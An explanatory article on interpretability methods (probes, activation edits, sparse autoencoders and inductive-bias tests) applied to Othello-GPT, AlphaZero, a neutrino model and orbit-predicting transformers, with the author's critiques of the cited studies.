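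*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*(*s*) + *û*(*û*·*h*(*s*′) − *û*·*h*(*s*)).

In an invented example with two activations and *û* = (0.6, 0.8), the original activations (1, 2) give an energy reading of 2.2, and the donor's activations (3, 1) give 2.6. The edit therefore adds 0.4*û* and produces (1.24, 2.32). If the rest of the network computes 4*h*<sub>1</sub> − 3*h*<sub>2</sub>, the output is −2 both before and after the edit. A perpendicular step of the same length, to (1.32, 1.76), changes the output from −2 to 0. Editing the energy therefore doesn't change this network's output, although an edit of the same size in another direction does. If the rest of the network computed 3*h*<sub>1</sub> + 4*h*<sub>2</sub> instead, the energy edit would raise the output from 11 to 13 and the perpendicular step would have no effect.

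Changing the activations in a different direction serves as a control. Almost any large change to a network's activations will affect its output. An effect is therefore evidence that the network uses a concept only if equally large changes in other directions have less effect, or if the output changes in the specific way the researcher predicted. Liao and Cao compare their edits with edits in random directions and in the directions of probes fitted to shuffled labels.

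A negative result can also mislead. Networks often encode a concept more than once, and replacing one copy has no effect if later layers use another.

### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which can change many times during a game.

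Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input was the list of moves so far, with each square represented by an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

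They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% at the best layer of an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, but only to 25.4% on the untrained one. The high error on the untrained network suggests that the probes were not computing the board from the moves by themselves.

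To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, for example turning a white disc on E6 black. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to move along, so they adjusted the activations *x* in small steps,

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations change. They made the edit at the fourth layer and again at every later layer, because later layers also receive information about the old board and can partly undo a single edit.

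For an edited board with eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move therefore counted as two errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board.

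Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network could not have seen these positions in training, yet its predictions fitted the edited boards even better, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit. The experiment did not compare these edits with random ones of the same size, but a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular impossible board. The evidence that the network uses its representation of the board is therefore strong, and it comes close to meeting the condition for a causal world model.

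### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe works very well on the same network if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% a nonlinear probe reached with black and white labels.

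A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

*c* = *m* × *t*.

If the activations encode *m* and *t* separately, a weighted sum can read either value but cannot multiply the two, just as no weighted sum of the two switches gives the state of the lamp in the earlier invented network. The linear probe for black and white could still detect empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected all of these and was right on half of the others by chance would score about 76%, which is close to the actual score.

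In hindsight, the relative labels "mine" and "yours" suit the game better because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. A network that uses them needs to learn the rule only once.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the more elaborate method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

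A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and Freeborn argues more generally that learned representations are often misaligned with the natural variables of a domain. In the Othello research, the nonlinear probe succeeded where the linear one failed, which suggests looking for a related concept that the network encodes more simply. If both probes fail, researchers have much less evidence about which concept to try next.

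Othello-GPT seems to combine its representation of the board with other methods when it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, its predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. The network still seems to use the board in the second half of the game, because edits to the representation worked there, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them.

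Other architectures learn the board as well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching their representations to the board without supervision. The next section covers whether such a representation helps a network learn new tasks about Othello.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and a search through possible continuations uses both. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network had nevertheless learned to represent the concepts human players use.

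They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function contains formulas for things like king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops. For each concept *c*, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, choosing the weights *w* and constant *b* to minimise

average of (*w*·*z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(Σ|*w<sub>i</sub>*| + |*b*|),

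where *z* contains the 16,384 activations at one layer. The penalty λ pushes most of the weights to zero, which limits what the probe can compute by itself. For yes-or-no concepts they passed the weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability.

They repeated this at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. The results show where and when each concept becomes readable. They also include two of the usual controls, the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0), and the probes did poorly on both for many concepts. Many scores began to rise around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. By 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an R² above 0.75.

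One concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, became easier to read from layer to layer. This suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's replies itself instead of leaving this to the search. Other concepts, such as the difference in material, were easiest to read at an early layer and then became much harder, so a researcher who looked only at the last layer would not have found them. McGrath and colleagues think that the network may use these concepts in intermediate steps and then discard them, or encode them in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

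The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation included 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to account for such captures, because its search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

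These results do not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts. The researchers point out that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the human concept, and that a held-out test cannot rule this out if the two are also correlated in the test data. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) state that concept methods like theirs show correlation, not causation.

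Intervening is difficult in chess because changing the position usually changes several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king. A researcher can edit the network's activations instead, but this may create a combination that no real position produces, and the network's output may then be meaningless. The Othello experiments avoided some of this difficulty because changing one disc always gives a definite board, even if no game could reach it, and the rules determine the legal moves on that board.

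### Finding concepts that have no name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players do not already have, so they had no labels for training a probe.

The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, hoping these would involve knowledge the network had learned only recently. In each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries such that *v*·*z* was higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, where *z* is the network's activations. This vector is meant to represent something AlphaZero selects moves to increase. Reversing the comparison finds things it selects moves to avoid.

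This produced many vectors, which Schut and colleagues then filtered. For each vector, they collected other positions that fitted it, called prototypes, and trained a student on some of them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on those positions. They kept a vector only if the training helped the student on prototypes it had not seen, and compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could reconstruct those vectors about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

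Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four chess grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper's percentages correspond to the following scores.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
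|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the study had no control group of players who studied other AlphaZero games. The second set of puzzles was different and may have been easier. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to leave the king exposed, which would help with puzzles on any concept. In the journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

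### Is teaching a concept better evidence than reading it?

For some purposes, teaching a concept to a student is a better test than probing for it. A probe can succeed even when the concept is useless for any further task, but a student who plays better after studying the prototypes has learned something useful. Teaching also doesn't require a name for the concept, so it avoids the mistake of looking for black and white pieces when the network encodes them as "mine" and "yours".

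However, the student network and the grandmasters saw positions that the researchers had selected with the vector *v*, together with AlphaZero's preferred moves, but not *v* itself. Their improvement suggests that these positions have something learnable in common, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses *v* to choose its moves. The benefit wasn't entirely specific to the concept, since students trained on prototypes also improved on random positions, though by less.

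The student network provides better-controlled evidence than the grandmasters do, because the researchers could train one copy on the prototypes and another on random positions. But the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero and probably shared many of its representations. The grandmasters didn't share them, which makes their improvement more interesting, but there were only four of them.

Schut and colleagues tested use separately by amplifying concepts inside AlphaZero. They replaced the activations *z* with

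(1 − α)*z* + αβ(|*z*|/|*v*|)*v*,

where α and β control the size of the change. They did this with known strategic themes, each of which came with 100 test positions and their solutions. Amplifying a theme led AlphaZero to find more of the solutions, and the vectors that had represented their themes most accurately on held-out data helped most. This is evidence that the network uses those themes, although the comparison was between better and worse concept vectors, not with random directions. The experiment did not cover the new concepts that the grandmasters learned.

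### A neutrino model with two outputs

PolarBERT is a transformer for IceCube, a detector whose sensors, frozen into the Antarctic ice, record faint flashes of light from neutrinos. Its developers pretrained it to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, a measure of how much light the sensors recorded. They then fine-tuned it to predict the neutrino's direction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) investigated which physical concepts PolarBERT encodes and which of them it uses.

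The network condenses each event into a summary of 256 activations, and the part that outputs the direction receives nothing else. The summary is therefore a convenient place to intervene, because no copy of a concept can bypass it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries, and about 16 of the features are active for a typical event. Replacing the summary with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, so the features preserve nearly all the information used to predict the direction.

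Only a few of the features matched any of the tested concepts. One is active for bright, clean events, in which the sensors record a lot of light and few pulses are of the kind most prone to noise. It distinguished these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91 (where 0.5 is chance), or 0.79 after the researchers matched the events on other properties such as the number of pulses.

Removing the bright-clean feature increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features that were active about as often, so the network made no noticeable use of it to predict direction. Copying the feature's values from clean events into noisy ones had no effect. Removing whole families of features that become more active as events get cleaner or noisier had almost no effect, except that in one of four separately trained autoencoders, removing the clean family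 changed the output by about 10°. The researchers attribute this change to a feature that was needed to reconstruct the summary and did not represent cleanness.

One important exception was a feature that is active for most events and, on average, more strongly active for brighter ones. The direction output depends heavily on this feature, and removing it increased the error by 15.0° for bright clean events and by 10.9° for dim ones. But both raising and lowering it made the predictions worse, so the direction output does not seem to use it as a measure of brightness.

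The conference abstract *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model* (Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026) describes the direction output as relying on a single axis with no simple physical meaning. In the full paper, this axis accounts for 98% of the output's sensitivity summed over all events but 0% for the median event, because a minority of very sensitive events dominates the total.

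The researchers then froze the network and trained a second output on the same summary to predict how far the first output's direction is from the true one. Whether an event is bright and clean doesn't indicate where the neutrino came from, but it should indicate how much to trust the estimate. The second output did use the features that the first did not.

| Features removed | Change in the direction error | Predicted error (plus 1°) multiplied by |
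|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| Clean family (194 features) | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| Noisy family (135 features) | −0.01° | 0.92 |

As expected, removing the features that signal a clean event makes the second output predict larger errors, and removing those that signal a noisy event makes it predict slightly smaller ones. These effects appeared with all four autoencoders. Whether the network counts as using these features therefore depends on which output is tested.

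### When a network uses a conserved quantity

Liao and Cao found a similar pattern in networks that predict how physical systems change. Their main example is a network that receives a pendulum's angle and velocity and predicts both a moment later. Energy stays constant as the pendulum swings, and a linear probe could read it from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. But the network doesn't need the energy to make this prediction, because the angle and velocity already determine what happens next.

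They replaced the energy with a donor's, as described above, for many pairs of inputs. For each pair, they recorded the difference in energy, Δφ, and the change in a number calculated from the network's output, Δ*g*. The correlation between the two,

τ = corr(Δ*g*, Δφ),

is near 1 if the output follows the energy. For predictions of the next state, τ was −0.01. They then trained a new output on the same frozen layer to predict the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends directly on its energy. For this output, τ was 0.97.

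| System | Quantity | R² of the probe | τ, next state | τ, output that needs the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fluid (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The pattern also appears in Poseidon-B (last row), a pretrained model with 158 million parameters for solving differential equations, and not only in small networks that the researchers trained themselves.

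The last column mainly checks that the method can detect use when it is there, since an output trained to report something that depends on energy can hardly avoid using energy. The main finding is the zeros in the column next to it, but they could be misleading. More energy makes a pendulum swing faster in whichever direction it is already moving. If *g* were the pendulum's velocity, the edits would raise *g* in half of the cases and lower it in the other half, so τ could be close to zero even if the network always used energy. Measuring the size of the change regardless of its sign would avoid this problem. It is still plausible that the pendulum network does not use energy, since its task doesn't require it.

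An intervention can also make a network seem to use a concept when it doesn't. For example, linear momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, which the network outputs, so editing the momentum direction can shift the output just because the two overlap. Liao and Cao found a τ of −0.71 for momentum, but they treat such cases as confounded.

### Reusing information that the network does not use

Whether a network uses a concept matters to someone who relies on its predictions in new conditions. Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe could read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. When the shortcut stopped working, six of the models still had an accuracy of 1.00 while the other six fell to 0.14, even though all twelve had the same probe score.

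The researchers report that their measure, the difference between the two kinds of τ, predicted the accuracies with a correlation of 0.97. Because the models fell into two such distinct groups, the high correlation shows little more than that the measure separated them. It is also unclear what the measure captured, because the researchers interpret a large difference in this experiment as a sign that a model uses the concepts it encodes, but their general advice interprets it as a sign that the model doesn't.

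A new output trained on frozen activations, however, can use information that the old one did not, as PolarBERT's second output does. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error in direction was 3.2°, compared with 51.3° for all events. Keeping the 20% with the most recorded charge, the best single measurement to select by, gave a median of 20.2°. The direction estimates had not changed, but physicists could now pick out the accurate ones.

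A classifier that combined five simple quantities, including charge and the number of pulses, separated the most accurate quarter of events from the least accurate quarter with an AUROC of 0.787. The second output reached 0.925, so the frozen summary held useful information beyond those five quantities. A linear output did about as well as the one with a hidden layer, so this information was easy to extract.

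However, a network does not always encode information it doesn't use. Liao and Cao trained one network to predict the next state of a wave, and a probe could read the wave's energy from it with an R² of only 0.13. The R² was 0.99 for a network trained on a target that needed the energy. A network can also lose information during further training. A probe could read the total charge from PolarBERT's summary with an R² of 0.997 before the network was fine-tuned to predict directions, and 0.960 afterwards. That loss is small, but the fine-tuning did not reward the network for keeping information that the direction output did not need. When reusing such a network, it is therefore worth also trying the version from before fine-tuning.

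## Did a network trained to predict orbits learn Newton's law of gravitation?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network learns something new, whereas probes and interventions examine a network as it stands. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it on a few examples of the gravitational force. It predicted the force badly in other cases, and they concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Two groups published replies in February 2026. One agreed that the network had failed and traced the failure to its design. The other argued that the network had encoded the force until the fine-tuning destroyed that encoding.

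The experiment parallels the step in physics from predicting orbits to explaining them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and the path of a cannonball. A network might predict orbits as well as Kepler did without representing anything like Newton's theory.

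### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never fully determine a function, so a learner has to fill in the rest. Its inductive bias is its tendency to choose some kinds of function over others. A physicist who knew the force on a planet at ten points of its orbit would look for a formula involving masses and distances. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a Newtonian world model should favour functions of the same quantities.

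Their test starts from a world model that assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*. They make up many small datasets by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset *D*. Call the resulting prediction function *m<sub>D</sub>*. If a state is missing from *D*, either label is acceptable for it, so they do not score predictions as right or wrong. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs, using two measures:

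R-IB = E[ **1**(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)) | φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = φ(*x<sub>j</sub>*) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ **1**(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)) | φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≠ φ(*x<sub>j</sub>*) ]

Here **1** equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. E averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB (for "respecting state") is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB (for "distinguishing state") is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

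For a small example, take a frog on a row of three lily pads, a comparison that MIT attributes to Vafa. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out R or L as it jumps right or left. The calls R and RRL both leave it on pad 2, and RR leaves it on pad 3. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies of a network make these predictions:

| Dataset | R (pad 2) | RRL (pad 2) | RR (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
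| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R and RRL share a state, and their predictions agree for three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. RR is in a different state from both. Its predictions agree with R's for one dataset and with RRL's for two. That makes three agreements in eight comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

Neither the R-IB nor the D-IB means much alone. A network that always predicted 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. A network that guessed at random and a perfect learner would both have a D-IB of about 0.5, because two independent random labels agree half the time, so only the R-IB would distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

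Unlike an ordinary probe, this test only requires the researcher to say which inputs share a state. It doesn't matter whether the network encodes Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", because both descriptions group the games the same way.

### From positions to forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the coordinates of the planets and the sun at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each axis into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could treat positions as tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

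On new solar systems, the network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. The score is this high partly because planets move slowly compared with the size of their orbits. By the paper's error figures, assuming that a planet stays where it was would already give an R² of about 0.998, measured against guessing each orbit's average position. But a hundred steps ahead, the network's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming no movement.

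Two moments in different orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so the researchers replaced "same" and "different" with a distance. For each pair of inputs they calculated

average over datasets of (*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*))²

and compared it with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples, and in each dataset the output was a weighted sum of the state variables. Pairs that were close for the oracle should have been close for the transformer. Instead, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

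They then fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct vector at 1% of the points in each orbit. Its predictions at the other points were mostly wrong. An oracle given the same labels did well by predicting each point's force from the two labelled points with the most similar true state.

### Five formulas from one network

To find out what law, if any, the network's predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches through formulas built from a fixed list of operations for one that is short and fits the data. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then searched for a formula that would reproduce its predictions from the planet's mass *m*<sub>1</sub>, the star's mass *m*<sub>2</sub> and the distance *r*. Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*².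 They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*<sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

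Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think this overinterprets the formulas. According to their appendix, the samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. That network had no information about which sample a point would end up in, so it could not have applied a different law to each. The formulas more likely differ because the predictions were too poor for any short formula to fit, so the search returned an arbitrary one each time. The second formula supports this explanation. If *m*<sub>1</sub> is in solar masses, as in the simulations, it never exceeds 0.001, and the formula is practically a constant, 0.54.

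The task may also have been unfair. A planet's acceleration depends on the star's mass and the distance between them, but not on the planet's own mass, so a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulations but had almost no effect on the coordinates. Even someone who knew Newton's law could not have calculated the forces from these orbits without the masses, which the oracle was given.

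Vafa and colleagues took some precautions against this. They revealed the force at two moments of every test orbit, so in principle the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In such pairs both bodies move visibly, and the ratio of their masses can be calculated from the sizes of their orbits. The resulting formula, *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e<sup>r</sup>*, was still wrong. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planet's mass didn't matter. The unfairness therefore weakens the five formulas as evidence but does not account for the failure.

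A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told what the numbers were. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Their training data presumably included a great deal about Newton's law, so their difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied.

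### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied R-IB and D-IB to the row of lily pads and to Othello. They compared five architectures: transformers, two older kinds of recurrent network (RNN and LSTM), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). They pretrained each to predict the next jump or move, and ran the same tests on networks that had not been pretrained as a baseline. Each cell gives the score without pretraining, then the score with it.

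| Architecture | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

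The pretrained networks scored well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the researchers added more. With five pads, pretraining still raised both scores for every architecture except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for all five architectures. The pretrained transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it was no better than the untrained transformer at giving the same board the same prediction, and it was worse at telling boards apart.

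A network can use a representation of the board to choose moves and still score badly on this test. That may explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which probes found a board inside Othello-GPT and edits to it changed the network's moves. The researchers assigned labels at random, so two boards that differed by one disc were as likely to get opposite labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents the board well probably represents nearly identical boards similarly, and after 100 examples it will tend to give them the same label. D-IB counts this against the network, even though it is a sensible way to generalise. The scores also depend heavily on the number of examples. When the researchers raised it from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

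Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They also split D-IB by whether two different boards had the same legal moves. For the transformer, it was 0.46 for pairs that did and 0.63 for pairs that didn't, so the network treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike. The other architectures showed the same pattern.

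However, boards with the same legal moves also tend to resemble each other in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which resemblance is responsible for the result. With five lily pads, for example, the frog can jump both ways from pads 2, 3 and 4. These pads share their legal moves and are on average 1.3 pads apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 apart. A network that only treated nearby pads as similar would produce the same difference in D-IB.

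### Othello networks on new tasks

Three further Othello tasks give the most useful results for someone who wants to reuse a network. Each network had to predict from the list of moves whether there are more black or white discs on the board, which half of the board has more black discs, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. It also improved the other four architectures on all three tasks. So these networks learned something reusable about the board, despite their low scores on the inductive bias probe.

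Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores transfer better, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without giving their signs. Recalculating the correlations for accuracy from their tables, with R-IB/(1 − D-IB) as the overall score for all ten networks, closely reproduces the published sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with higher scores did worse on the new tasks. This is mostly due to the untrained RNN, which has a very high overall score because its D-IB is 0.99, and was one of the least accurate networks. The claim still fails when the untrained networks are left out, because the pretrained RNN then has the highest overall score and the lowest accuracy on every task. The data therefore do not support the view that the probe predicts how well a network will transfer.

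### Was the design to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, and look for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues built it. They first consider the 7,000 bins on each axis. Each bin has its own vector, which starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001.

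Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these vectors in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They found an R² of only about 0.86 between the probe's output and the true coordinate. When they drew a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without a good map of space can't compute distances, or a force that depends on them.

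They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. For *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*<sup>1.33</sup> / *D*<sup>1.15</sup>.

With twice as many bins, an equally good map therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins helped more than making the vectors longer.

I doubt that the poor map is the whole explanation. The network predicted positions to within a small fraction of an orbit, which would be very hard if it hadn't learned which bins were neighbours. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it may store the fine detail in a form that a linear probe misses.

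Liu and colleagues prefer to drop the bins and use the coordinates directly. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, sometimes until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. When they added a little random noise to the positions during training, the network learned to handle such errors and predicted orbits better than the best network with bins.

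A good map was still not enough to produce a Newtonian representation. That depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network encoded quantities such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes when it was given a long history of positions, as if it were fitting Kepler's ellipse and continuing along it. It encoded the force when it was given only two positions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the length of the history determines whether a transformer becomes a Keplerian or a Newtonian model.

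A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. If a planet's positions at equal intervals Δ*t* are *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub>, its acceleration at the middle one is approximately

*a* ≈ (*r*<sub>3</sub> − 2*r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>) / Δ*t*².

A planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is 1, passes the point (1, 0). Its horizontal coordinates at three times centered on that moment and separated by Δ*t* = 0.2, the interval that Liu and colleagues used, are 0.980067, 1 and 0.980067. The formula gives an acceleration of −0.997, close to the true −1. A network given *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> therefore needs only the acceleration to predict *r*<sub>3</sub>. If its prediction is accurate, the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of its inputs and output. Finding the force in such a network is much less surprising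 than finding it in one that could have predicted the orbit in another way.

The recipe also wouldn't have worked on the original data. The sun's pull changes the Earth's movement from one week to the next by only about 0.014 times the Earth's distance from the sun, which is the width of one of Vafa and colleagues' bins. Because positions are rounded this coarsely, a network needs many past positions to estimate the acceleration at all.

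Liu and colleagues used the same gravitational pull for every orbit, so their networks could not learn how the force depends on mass. The Keplerian networks, which used the long history, predicted better, so someone who only wants forecasts would choose them. Someone who wants to read off forces might prefer a network with the short history.

### Reading the force from a frozen network

Internò and colleagues have a different explanation. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and fitted a linear probe to predict the force from the activations at one of its later layers. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits whose properties, such as the star's mass, lay outside the training range.

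| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| MLP probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

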